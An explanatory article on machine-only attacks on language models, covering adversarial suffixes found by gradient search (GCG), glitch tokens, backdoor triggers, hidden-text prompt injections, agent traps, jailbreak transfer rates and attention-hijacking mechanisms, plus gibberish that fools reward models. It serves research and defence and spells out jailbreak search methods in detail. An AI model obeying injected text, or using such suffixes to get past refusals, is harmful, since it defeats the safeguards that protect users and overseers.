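# Machine-only attacks on language models: adversarial suffixes, trigger tokens and hidden text

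## What is a machine-only attack?

A machine-only attack is an input that steers an AI model through something a person cannot perceive or understand. It may be a string that looks like gibberish, a rare word that sets off an odd response, a sentence in invisible type, or a photograph with changes too small to see. Computer scientists have studied such inputs in image-recognition systems for more than a decade, and since 2023 much of the work has concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Machine-only attacks are usually contrasted with semantic attacks, which steer a model through their ordinary meaning. A false claim of authority, for example, could also fool a person. The contrast matters outside computer security because it bears on whether manipulating an AI system differs in kind from manipulating a person, or only in degree.

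Text that looks like gibberish can change which product a language model recommends. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) gave Llama-2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, a catalogue of ten fictitious coffee machines and a shopper's request for an affordable one. The model almost never mentioned a $199 machine called ColdBrew Master. The researchers then added a short string of word fragments and stray punctuation to the machine's catalogue entry. One fragment overlapped with the product's name, but nothing in the string reads as a recommendation. The model now put ColdBrew Master at the top of its list in most of 200 trials, and a sample answer called it "relatively inexpensive". When the researchers shuffled the order of the products, the string raised the machine's rank in only about 40 per cent of trials, and for a second,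 cheaper machine, a string made for one fixed order lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. Strings that they optimised on shuffled lists were much more reliable when the order changed.

Hidden text needs no such engineering. In *Prompt injection*, the programmer Simon Willison describes a trick that the computer scientist Mark Riedl played on Microsoft's Bing in 2023. Riedl's academic profile had a white background, so he wrote a note there in white letters, asking Bing to say that he was an expert on time travel. Visitors couldn't see the note, but Bing began to describe him that way. It later stopped, according to an unattributed article on grishka's personal page.

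### How text reaches a model

A language model works on numbers, so software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A common word may be a single token, while a rare surname may take four. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. In the smallest version of Llama-2, the list has 4,096 numbers. Training sets these values, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings.

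Both of the tricks above depend on this step. If software extracts the text of a page and discards its styling, a sentence produces the same tokens whether it was white or black. Any sequence of tokens is a valid input, so the model runs the same arithmetic on gibberish as on prose, and no earlier stage rejects a string for making no sense.

The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, where the numbers at each position mix with those from earlier positions. At the end the model gives every token *v* in the vocabulary a score *s*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

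P(*v* | text so far) = exp(*s*ᵥ) / Σ exp(*s*), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token. The opening words of an answer therefore strongly influence the rest. Once a list begins with "1. ColdBrew Master", a description of that machine is most likely to follow, so Kumar and Lakkaraju searched only for a string that made those opening words probable.

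Refusals come from the same process. After its first round of training, on very large amounts of text, a model will continue almost anything, including harmful requests. Developers then typically train it on examples of good answers, some of which are polite refusals. They also collect judgements, from people or other models, about which of two answers is better, and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more probable. The model learns to respond to certain requests by giving a high probability to words that open a refusal. Many companies also put separate filters around the model, but the model itself has no list of rules to check before it answers. An attacker who can make a compliant opening more probable than a refusal is therefore much closer to getting a harmful answer. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) made this approach widely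 known with adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker finds by search and adds after a request to change the response. Kumar and Lakkaraju used its search method in their coffee machine study.

A language model receives all its input in one stream. In the coffee-machine experiment, the software joined the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the catalogue and the shopper's question into a single text. Marker tokens show where each part begins, and developers train models to give instructions from the developer and the user more weight than the surrounding material, but nothing in the design guarantees that models will do so.

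Engineers have met this problem before. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it to the old telephone network, which carried commands to the switch on the same line as the caller's voice, so a person could operate the switch by whistling. In the 1980s, a new signalling system fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness. In an attack known as SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers can prevent this by marking the input so that the database never treats it as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that similar attacks on language models may never be fully preventable in this way, because inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

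A prompt injection is an instruction placed in material a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows it instead of the user's instructions. The term only partly overlaps with "machine-only attack". A plainly visible sentence in an email can be a prompt injection, even though a person can read it. An adversarial suffix that users type into their own chat window is machine-only, but it isn't a prompt injection because it isn't placed in anyone else's material.

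### Three families

Machine-only attacks fall into three families, according to what a person is missing.

Some machine-only attacks use strings that look meaningless to a person, such as the coffee-machine string and adversarial suffixes. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) reports gibberish prompts that made Vicuna-7B, a small open model, output a chosen harmless sentence, for instance that a certain footballer is a former professional or that *Porrorchis* is a genus of worms. Such prompts may not be entirely meaningless. The one for the worms contained the words "family" and "genus", so a patient reader might have guessed that it was about biology.

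Some attacks rely on responses the model learned in training, which a person can't infer from reading the text. A glitch token is in the model's vocabulary but was so rare in training that the model behaves erratically when it appears. A backdoor trigger is a word or string that someone has deliberately trained a model to respond to in a special way. For example, a developer could train a model to reply in rhyme whenever the word "teapot" appears. A reader would understand the word but couldn't tell from the text why the model replied in rhyme.

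A person could understand hidden text if they could see it. Riedl's note is in ordinary English, and so is a line on the web page of Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, that asks chatbots to include the word "cow" in their output. According to Packt's *Indirect prompt injection*, he hid the line with a white font. Altered images can belong with hidden text or with meaningless strings, because the changed pixels may encode a readable instruction or may be optimised noise that would mean nothing to a person even if they could see it.

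Attackers can often pursue one goal by several of these routes. A good deal of attack text falls between pure noise and a plain command and only partly makes sense. *StealthRank* (2025) returned to the coffee-machine task with a newer model, Llama 3.1. One of its examples promotes a machine with a garbled sentence about budget and a washable timer, which a shopper might take for bad translation. Another text for the same machine is a plain command to prefer it over every other machine on the list.

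### The claim under test

The claim in question is that machine-only attacks show that manipulating an AI system differs in kind from manipulating a person. This could mean several things. The strongest reading is that people have no comparable weaknesses, which a single good human example would refute. A weaker reading is that manipulating people usually works through what they understand and believe, so an attack that bypasses understanding is a different sort of act, even if people are occasionally open to it. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to engage a person's reasons. The attacker's method might also be what differs, because an attacker can copy, reset and measure a model in ways that nobody can apply to a person. If none of these readings holds up, the difference is one of degree, meaning that the same weaknesses are larger or easier to exploit in models.

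Four questions help to keep these readings apart.

A person can perceive the signal in a forged letter. The victim sees every word and the signature, and is wrong only about who wrote them.

*Does it make sense to a person?* A flattering lie has to. A compliment in a language the hearer does not speak flatters nobody.

*Does it work through its meaning?* A flashing light can set off a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy. The person sees the light clearly, but it carries no message.

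*Could the same search find the attack against a person?* A fraudster can send two versions of a begging letter to two groups of people and keep the one that brings in more money. This search is slow and doesn't show the fraudster which change to try next. An attacker who can read a model's weights, which is called white-box access, can calculate a gradient that shows how a small change in each input number would raise or lower a chosen score. Kumar and Lakkaraju ran 2,000 rounds of such a search for each product. A person would remember the earlier attempts, and no instrument can measure these gradients in a brain.

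| Attack | Perceptible? | Makes sense? | Works through meaning? | Same search against a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | Yes | No, or barely | Open to dispute | Not directly |
| Glitch token | Yes | Seldom | No | An accident of training, which a search can only uncover |
| Backdoor trigger | Usually | Often | No | The attacker trains it in |
| Hidden text | No | Yes, once visible | Yes | Needs no search |
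| Altered image | The change is not | Only if it encodes words | Depends on what it encodes | Not directly |
| Visible false claim of authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trial and error works on both |

The column on meaning is the hardest to fill in, since even a fluent prompt may not work through its meaning. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for readable instructions unrelated to the task. A language model wrote candidates about tone, ritual or persona. A filter removed any containing words from the subject, such as "equation" or "number" for mathematics, and the search kept and varied the highest-scoring ones. On Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model in the study, the winning prompts averaged 73 per cent across seven benchmarks, against 60 per cent for a standard prompt to reason step by step. On a model with 0.8 billion parameters, they did slightly worse than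 the standard prompt. Other prompts from the same kind of search pushed models towards answer A more strongly than a direct order to pick the first answer. A person could read these prompts but would be unlikely to predict their effect. Meaning may still play a part, because the prompts that favoured answer A dwelt on primacy.

Hidden text supports the claim less than its strangeness suggests. If Riedl's letters were black, anyone could read and understand the note. A human researcher writing his biography would probably have ignored it, because people usually keep track of who is speaking to them and what authority that person has. A model that receives everything in one stream does this less reliably. That difference may turn out to be important, but it has little to do with whether the text is hidden.

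### Traps for perception and traps for reasoning

A similar distinction appears in recent work on AI agents, which are models that browse, buy or send messages on a user's behalf. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes six classes of ways that a web page or other digital resource can mislead an agent, grouped by which part of the agent's operation they target. Two of the classes matter most here.

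Content-injection traps target an agent's perception by exploiting differences between the page a person sees and the code the agent processes. An attacker can put an instruction in an HTML comment, in a label meant for screen readers, or in text that the page's styling moves off the screen. A server can also check whether a visitor looks like an agent and, if so, send it a page that looks identical but contains extra instructions. Attackers can also hide commands in formatting code or in the least significant bits of an image's colour values. Franklin and colleagues cite a test on 280 web pages in which instructions hidden in HTML elements altered 15 to 29 per cent of summaries, depending on the model. They also cite a benchmark in which simple injections partly took over agents in up to 86 per cent of scenarios, although the attackers achieved their full goal far less often.

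Semantic-manipulation traps target reasoning without giving an overt command. An attacker might fill a page with phrases such as "the industry-standard solution" so that a model's summary of the page is biased the same way. Franklin and colleagues connect this to the framing effect, in which people judge the same facts differently when the wording changes. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1981. Some of Franklin and colleagues' evidence shows human-like behaviour in models. Models judged identical texts differently when researchers changed the author's name, and shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading distressing stories.

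This division is close to the one between machine-only and semantic attacks, but it is based on the agent's components, so a single class can include both attacks that could fool a person and attacks that could not. Franklin and colleagues describe the payload of a content-injection trap as "syntactically hidden but semantically active", which fits Riedl's note exactly. The description fits less well with the noise-like image changes they place in the same class, some of which contain no sentence. A hidden channel can even carry standard techniques for persuading people. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tests six leading models with planted instructions based on the principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini identified in people, including authority.

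An attack that works far better on machines than on people is still not machine-only if a person can see and understand it. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which pop-up windows diverted agents from their tasks, though a person would have dismissed them immediately. They put these pop-ups in a separate class, traps for action. From the pop-ups alone, the difference between how people and machines respond looks like one of degree.

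## How are gibberish strings that steer a model found?

People have no intuition for which strings of tokens (word fragments) will steer a model, so attackers use a program to find them. The program starts with a meaningless string, changes a token, checks whether the desired output has become more likely, and repeats this thousands of times.

### The score that the search lowers

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, describe the problem in its general form. (TROPT is an open-source toolkit that collects these search methods.) The attacker picks a model, a text with a gap in it, and a loss, which is a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The program then looks for the tokens that, placed in the gap, make the loss as small as possible. For an adversarial suffix, the gap comes right after the request, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the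 target's probability:

L = −log P(target | request + suffix)

The probability of a whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, where *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the target's tokens:

L = −Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | request + suffix + *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer a question about the weather with "Ahoy, captain", and that this target is three tokens long, counting the comma. If each token has a probability of 0.1, the target has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the loss is 6.91, using natural logarithms. A change to the suffix raises the three probabilities to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2, so the target's probability is now 0.01 and the loss is 4.61. The model would still almost never say "Ahoy, captain", but the lower loss shows that the change helped. Every tenfold rise in probability lowers the loss by 2.30,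 and a loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to produce the target.

The choice of target also affects which suffix the search finds. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* targets an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the subject. If the target were only "Sure", the search could settle on a suffix that changed the subject, because a request to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" a likely first word.

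### Choosing the next token to change

The program can't try every string. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible 20-token suffixes. Even changing a single token in a given suffix can produce about 640,000 different strings, and the program would have to run the model on each one to learn its loss.

Gradients narrow this down. If *e* is the embedding of the current token and *e*′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, the gradient ∇L gives an estimate of how much the swap would change the loss:

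estimated change = (*e*′ − *e*) · ∇L

The program can work this out for every token in the vocabulary without running the model again for each one. The method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, uses these estimates as a shortlist. Each step goes as follows:

1. The program calculates the gradient at all 20 positions in the suffix.
2. At each position, it lists the 256 replacements with the largest estimated fall in loss. That makes 5,120 possible swaps.
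3. It draws 512 of these at random, makes each swap in a separate copy of the suffix, and runs the model to measure the true loss of each copy.
4. It keeps the copy with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

The researchers ran 500 steps, or 256,000 trials. This is fewer than it would take to test every single-token change to just one suffix.

The third step is needed because the estimates are often wrong. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in an embedding, but replacing one token with another is a jump. In the "Ahoy, captain" example, suppose the program is considering three replacements for one token, and the current loss is 6.91. These numbers are invented:

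| Replacement | Estimated loss | Loss when tested |
|---|---|---|
| lemon | 3.41 | 7.20 |
| harbour | 5.01 | 4.61 |
| of | 6.51 | 6.60 |

Based on the estimates alone, the program would have chosen "lemon", which would have raised the loss. After testing the candidates, it keeps "harbour" instead. The word happens to suit a nautical greeting, but the program selects only for low loss and would have kept a stray bracket if that had lowered the loss further.

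A suffix that works on only one request is of limited use, so the researchers also searched for universal ones. They added up the losses for several requests and looked for a single suffix that lowered the total. The search worked best when they started with one request and added the next only after the suffix succeeded on all the earlier ones. The total can also include losses from several models if they share a vocabulary.

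GCG requires white-box access, but some other searches don't. Ben-Tov and Sharif sort search methods into three groups. The gradient-based group includes GCG. Continuous-relaxation methods adjust the embeddings smoothly, as though a position could hold a blend of several tokens, and convert the result back into real tokens during the search or at the end. Zeroth-order methods use no gradients from the target model. Some use random search, which tries random changes and keeps those that work better. Others use a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best strings so far, or use gradients from a different, open model.

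### From film reviews to chatbots

Researchers used gradients to choose token swaps well before ChatGPT appeared. Ben-Tov and Sharif trace the idea to HotFlip, a 2018 method for fooling programs that classify text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues built on HotFlip in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), looking for short strings that would have the same effect on any text they were attached to. They began with copies of the word "the" and swapped tokens to lower the average loss over a batch of texts.

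One target was a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The researchers barred the search from using opinion words, since otherwise it could have picked an obvious insult. The search returned three unrelated words, one of them an actor's surname. Putting these in front of every positive review cut the model's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. A ten-word trigger cut it to 13 per cent.

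Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they put a single negative word in front of the second sentence, one model labelled 99.43 per cent of the pairs in which it did follow as contradictions. This trigger is less strange than the one for film reviews, because a negative word has some connection with contradiction. The words they found by searching with two models also worked on a third, cutting its accuracy on the same kind of pair from 91 per cent to about 1 per cent or less.

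These models only chose a label, whereas a chatbot can produce any text. An earlier method, AutoPrompt (2020), had limited success against chatbots. It differs from GCG in a seemingly minor way. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in the string and tries replacements only there, while GCG draws its trials from every position. In the GCG paper's comparison, each method had 512 trials a step to make a model output an exact harmful sentence. On Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt succeeded for 25 per cent of the sentences and GCG for 88 per cent. On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2, the figures were 3 and 57 per cent.

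GCG's universal suffixes did even better, though their goal was easier because any reasonable attempt to comply with a harmful request counted as a success. The researchers fitted one suffix to 25 requests and tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98 per cent of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84 per cent with Llama-2.

The result that drew most attention was transfer to commercial models whose weights the researchers couldn't read. They made suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tried them on 388 harmful requests. The percentages below are for models available in 2023:

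| Model | Request alone | One suffix, made on Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of several suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The figures in the right-hand column are closest to those usually quoted, but they are for an attacker who tries up to four suffixes and needs only one to work. For PaLM-2, the researchers also counted a success if any of eight answers complied. A single suffix was much less reliable, and on Claude 2 no attack worked more than about one time in fifty. These results don't show how well such strings work against current, defended models.

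Longer searches did not always produce better suffixes. In one run of 500 steps, success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then began to fall, although the loss on the open models did not rise again. The suffix was apparently becoming specialised to the models used in the search. Rewording the request also helped. One researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, for instance by asking for a tutorial instead of instructions, and nearly all of them then succeeded. An attack that combines a gibberish suffix with a better-phrased request is partly machine-only and partly semantic.

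### Gibberish that produces ordinary answers

The same search also finds gibberish that makes models do ordinary things, so its success may not depend only on gaps in safety training. Such gaps could still explain most of the chatbot results so far, which involve getting past a refusal, because safety training may not cover strange inputs.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for unintelligible prompts that would have the same effect as a normal one. To measure how close two prompts are, they compared the answers that a model tends to give to each. If *p*\* is the original prompt, *p* is the new one and *d* is an answer, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

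KL(*p*\* ‖ *p*) = average of [log P(*d* | *p*\*) − log P(*d* | *p*)], over answers *d* that the model gives to *p*\*

The divergence is zero when the two prompts give each answer the same probability. The first term does not depend on the new prompt, so the search can ignore it. The remaining term is −log P(*d* | *p*), summed over a sample of answers. This is the same loss that GCG lowers to find an adversarial suffix, except that the target here is a set of 100 typical answers to a normal question.

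Melamed and colleagues did this for 100 everyday prompts on Vicuna-7B. They also showed the same answers to GPT-4 and asked it to guess each prompt. The garbled prompt was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in 92 per cent of cases when the search started from that guess, and in 54 per cent when it started from arbitrary tokens. One original prompt asked for a description of how stars form. GPT-4's guess, which asked what leads to the creation of new stars, had a divergence of 16.3 from the original. The search found a jumble of fragments ending in a misspelt word, with a divergence of 4.4.

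The comparison somewhat favours the search, because the program, unlike GPT-4, could measure its loss at every step. Oddly, a clear paraphrase still changed the model's behaviour more than a string of fragments did.

The twins are partly readable. For example, the twin of a request for two ways to aerate soil still contains the words "aerate soil". The apparently meaningless fragments also affect the model's behaviour. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing tokens one at a time with a marker for an unknown token, and the replacements generally changed the model's behaviour more in the twins than in the original prompts. Limiting the search to tokens found in ordinary English text gave results that were about as good, so the strings did not need foreign characters or rare symbols. Rewarding the search for producing fluent text made the twins a worse match for the original prompts.

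The twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 twins from Vicuna-7B to a range of models and had GPT-4 judge whether each response faithfully answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top mark on 75, Vicuna-7B on 71, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. Gemini Pro had no part in the search, so its slight lead over Vicuna-7B suggests that some models were working out the question from the readable words that remained. A person might be able to do the same with some of the prompts. For other prompts, the search never found a close twin.

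*Talking Nonsense* set a stricter test, in which the model had to reproduce a particular sentence. The targets were 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 200 news headlines, 200 first lines of corporate emails and 200 harmful sentences. For each target, the researchers ran GCG for 1,000 steps to find a 20-token prompt. Vicuna-7B produced the exact text for 66 per cent of the Wikipedia sentences, 40 per cent of the headlines and 35 per cent of the email lines. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 were 40, 29 and 20 per cent.

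The search succeeded most often on the harmful sentences, at 81 per cent for Vicuna-7B and 55 per cent for Llama-2. Safety training had evidently not made them harder to elicit this way. One likely reason is that these sentences were more predictable to the models than the headlines and emails. Predictability and length seem to matter more than whether a sentence is harmful. On Vicuna-7B, the search succeeded 91 per cent of the time for targets of up to ten tokens, but less than 20 per cent for targets of more than 22 tokens. When the target was a random string of tokens, the success rate was below 3 per cent. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on the Wikipedia sentences from 40 to 67 per cent on Llama-2.

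The researchers also compared the gibberish with a plain instruction to repeat the target sentence. Successful gibberish prompts made the target more probable than the instruction did on the Llama-2 models, but the instruction usually did better on the Vicuna models. They then tested a version of Llama-2 that had been further trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Gibberish prompts still made it produce 36 per cent of 60 sentences about the books, compared with 66 per cent for the original model.

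These prompts break easily. Removing or replacing one token stopped more than 70 per cent of the successful ones from working, and removing the punctuation disabled 97 per cent. People and most models can usually understand a sentence with a word missing, but most of these prompts produced the target only in the exact form the search had found.

### When AI agents write the search program

By 2026, AI systems were improving these search methods. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent read the code and results of 33 earlier methods, wrote a new search program rather than writing attack strings itself, ran the program, looked at the score and tried again, with little human involvement.

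In one task, unrelated to refusals or harmful content, each program had to find a 15-token input that would make a model output ten tokens the researchers had drawn at random from its vocabulary. Every program could use the same amount of computation. Random tokens have no topic or familiar phrasing to exploit, which probably explains why GCG failed on them so often in *Talking Nonsense*. They are therefore a fairly clean test of how good a search is.

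An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran 100 experiments on three open models in turn. For comparison, the researchers used standard software to tune the settings of 25 earlier methods on one of those models, Qwen-2.5-7B, with 100 trials per method. On that model, the agent's best program reached a loss of 0.12, roughly a tenth of the best tuned method's 1.41. On new targets, its loss was 0.27, about an eighth of the tuned method's 2.24.

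The advantage was much weaker elsewhere. Averaged over five models, the loss on new targets was 1.85 for the agent's program and 2.51 for the best tuned method. On Llama-2-7B the agent's program did worse, at 4.49 against 3.05, even though the agent had used that model during development. A lower loss means that the target became more probable, but the attack may still have failed.

The agent mostly recombined existing ideas, which was enough to beat the methods people had designed, at least on average. Its best program combined known continuous-relaxation techniques with a known way of rescaling gradients, and the agent then tried dozens of variants that changed only the settings. Its few new ideas were mostly ways to get the search improving again after it had stalled. When the researchers gave the agent only GCG and an internet connection, without the collection of earlier methods, its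 best loss on Qwen-2.5-7B was 2.12.

In the same experiment, four of the 33 earlier methods used no gradients, and their average losses across the five models ranged from 10.5 to 15.7, compared with 4.4 for GCG without any tuning. The researchers had removed parts of some methods that help specifically with refusals, so the figures don't measure how well each method would work as a practical attack. But they suggest that trial and error is far less effective than a search using gradients for the same amount of computing. An attacker searching for a string that worked on a person would also be limited to trial and error.

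The task also had an easy solution. The ten-token target fit inside the 15-token input, so a prompt could contain the target and ask the model to repeat it. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that it could start the search from the target itself. The researchers told it to stop because this avoided the problem and they wanted better search methods.

An AI system attacking another AI system does not need to understand why a string works or be able to think one up. It needs a search program, computing time, and either the target's weights or a similar open model from which a string might transfer. The programs are easy to get, and with TROPT, running GCG takes a few lines of code. Agents can now also adapt these programs. But the methods in *Claudini* all assume white-box access to the model on which they search, so an agent attacking a closed model would still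 have to rely on transfer or a different kind of search.

One such alternative is to train a model as the attacker, but a language model asked to propose attacks tends to write ordinary language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) got around this limitation in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They attacked a reward model, which developers train on judgements about which answers are better and then use to score another model's answers during its training. The attacking model wrote an answer in its own vocabulary, and software looked up the same token numbers in the reward model's vocabulary, where they stood for different pieces of text. This turned the answer into gibberish. The researchers used the reward model's scores to train the attacker, which gradually learned to write answers that turned into high-scoring nonsense.

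The attacker had no access to the reward model's weights or gradients. After training on 10,000 prompts, it produced gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question 97.6 per cent of the time. In a second version, which shuffled the vocabulary once at random and then kept that order, all 800 test answers outscored GPT-5's. Strings of random tokens never outscored GPT-5's answers, so the reward model was not simply scoring anything unfamiliar highly.

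Zhang and colleagues scrambled the vocabulary, which ordinary training does not do, and switched off a standard penalty for drifting from the model's original way of writing. A model in normal training would therefore be less likely to produce this kind of text. A person reading the answers would spot it immediately, but a training run that relied only on the scores would reward it.

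## Why does a string that means nothing to people change what a model does?

A search program can find a string that works without showing why it works. To learn why, researchers look inside open models as they process the string, and block or alter parts of the calculation. Some have studied where in the model a suffix takes effect. Others have asked whether the string is a signal with no connection to language, or badly garbled language that the model can still partly read, in which case the attack may work through meaning.

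### The last few positions before the answer

Each layer uses a calculation called attention to mix in information from earlier positions, giving some positions more weight than others. The model chooses the first word of its answer using the information gathered at the last position before it, so a suffix that gets enough weight there can leave the request with little influence on that word.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found that adversarial suffixes hijack a model's attention to an unusual degree. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, fitting each suffix to a single harmful request. They then tried every suffix on 741 requests, nearly 900,000 combinations in all. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 per cent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 per cent.

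A few marker tokens separate the user's message from the answer. They have no content, but they are the last thing the model processes before its first word. Researchers took 1,000 successful attacks, cut the attention link from the suffix to these markers and changed nothing else, and the attacks failed almost every time. Cutting the links from the suffix to other text, such as the opening words of the answer, stopped an attack only occasionally.

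The suffix does more than supply an agreeable opening for the rest of the answer to follow. When the researchers wrote such an opening into the answer themselves, cutting the link still stopped more than 60 per cent of the attacks for most suffixes.

They also ran the test in reverse. They took 300 pairs, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request, and copied the attention output at the markers from the successful attack into the failed one. The model then complied in most cases, although the text of the failed prompt had not changed.

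To measure how much each part of the text contributes at the last marker, Ben-Tov and colleagues used a dominance score. If *c* is the suffix's contribution and *t* is the total from all the text, both of them lists of numbers, then:

dominance = (*c* · *t*) / (*t* · *t*)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest of the text scores 0.25. The scores always add up to 1.

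The researchers compared GCG suffixes with random characters, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, forceful demands for a greeting, and a hand-written jailbreak (a plain-language prompt meant to get past a refusal). The GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other additions, averaged over the upper half of the layers. In one example, the request's contribution began to decline after the seventh layer, and the suffix became dominant after the fifteenth.

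Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant. The link was strongest at layer 20, where the rank correlation was 0.55 (0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match exactly). That is a moderate correlation, and it leaves much of the difference between suffixes unexplained. The trend remained when the researchers looked only at attempts that ended in refusal, so it was not simply a by-product of success.

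The finding also suggested a defence. The researchers picked out the strongest 1 per cent of the attention links from the user's text to the markers and reduced them to a tenth of their strength, without specifying which part of the text was the suffix. Attacks that had succeeded 60 per cent of the time then succeeded 9 per cent of the time on Gemma 2, 16 per cent on Qwen 2.5 and 24 per cent on Llama 3.1. Scores on general tests fell by about two percentage points at most. All the suffixes were made without the defence in place, so these figures don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it.

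### Moving away from refusal

A suffix can be dominant without changing the answer, so the direction in which it moves the model's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) also matters. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For each of four open models, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for. Some suffixes failed on their own request but worked on others.

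The researchers described each attempt in relation to the refusal direction, which is a model's average activations over many harmful requests minus its average activations over many harmless ones. Andy Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

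Let *r* be the refusal direction, *a* the activations at the end of a request on its own, and *a*′ the activations once a suffix has been added. The suffix push is the distance that the suffix moves the model away from refusal:

suffix push = *a* · *r* − *a*′ · *r*

The orthogonal shift is the size of the remaining movement, at right angles to the refusal direction. Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers and the refusal direction is (1, 0). If a suffix moves the activations from (5, 2) to (1, 5), the suffix push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

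Ball and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 990,000 attempts for each language model. The table gives the effect of each measure on its own and when the analysis includes the other measures. A positive number means attacks succeeded more often as the measure rose. A value of 1 means the odds of success grew by a factor of about 2.7 for each increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the measure.

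| Measure | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, with the others | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, with the others | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push predicted transfer in all four models. Orthogonal shift also predicted transfer when analyzed alone, but after controlling for suffix push, its effect was small and changed sign from model to model. Requests that initially activated the refusal direction more strongly were harder to attack on three of the models, and on Vicuna this had a larger effect than suffix push.

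Similarity of meaning between two requests had little to do with whether a suffix transferred from one to the other. A suffix that worked like an argument about a particular topic should transfer best to requests on related topics. Suffixes did transfer slightly better between similar requests, but similarity explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in success on every model. By the same measure, the geometric analysis explained 69 per cent on Qwen, 59 per cent on Llama 2, 50 per cent on Vicuna and 19 per cent on Llama 3.2.

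These correlations may have a less interesting explanation. The refusal direction separates requests that a model tends to refuse from those it tends to answer, so any input that leads to compliance, including a polite and persuasive one, might show a large push. Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiments with cut and copied links give stronger evidence of cause and may explain where the push comes from. If the harmful request hardly contributes at the last position, little is left there to trigger a refusal. But Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the size of the suffix's contribution and left its direction for later work, so this connection is still a guess.

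### A separate route through the model

Gibberish can do more than get a model past a refusal. The same kind of search can find strings that make a model describe how stars form or name a genus of worms. A push away from refusal can't explain these outputs, because it doesn't determine which sentence the model writes.

In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) studied prompts for a harmless task, completing facts such as which continent an island belongs to. They used two small models from Meta's open OPT family. Some prompts were ordinary phrases written by people, and others were five-token strings found by AutoPrompt, the forerunner of GCG. A third kind consisted of five embeddings that a search set directly. These didn't have to match any token in the vocabulary, so nobody could type them.

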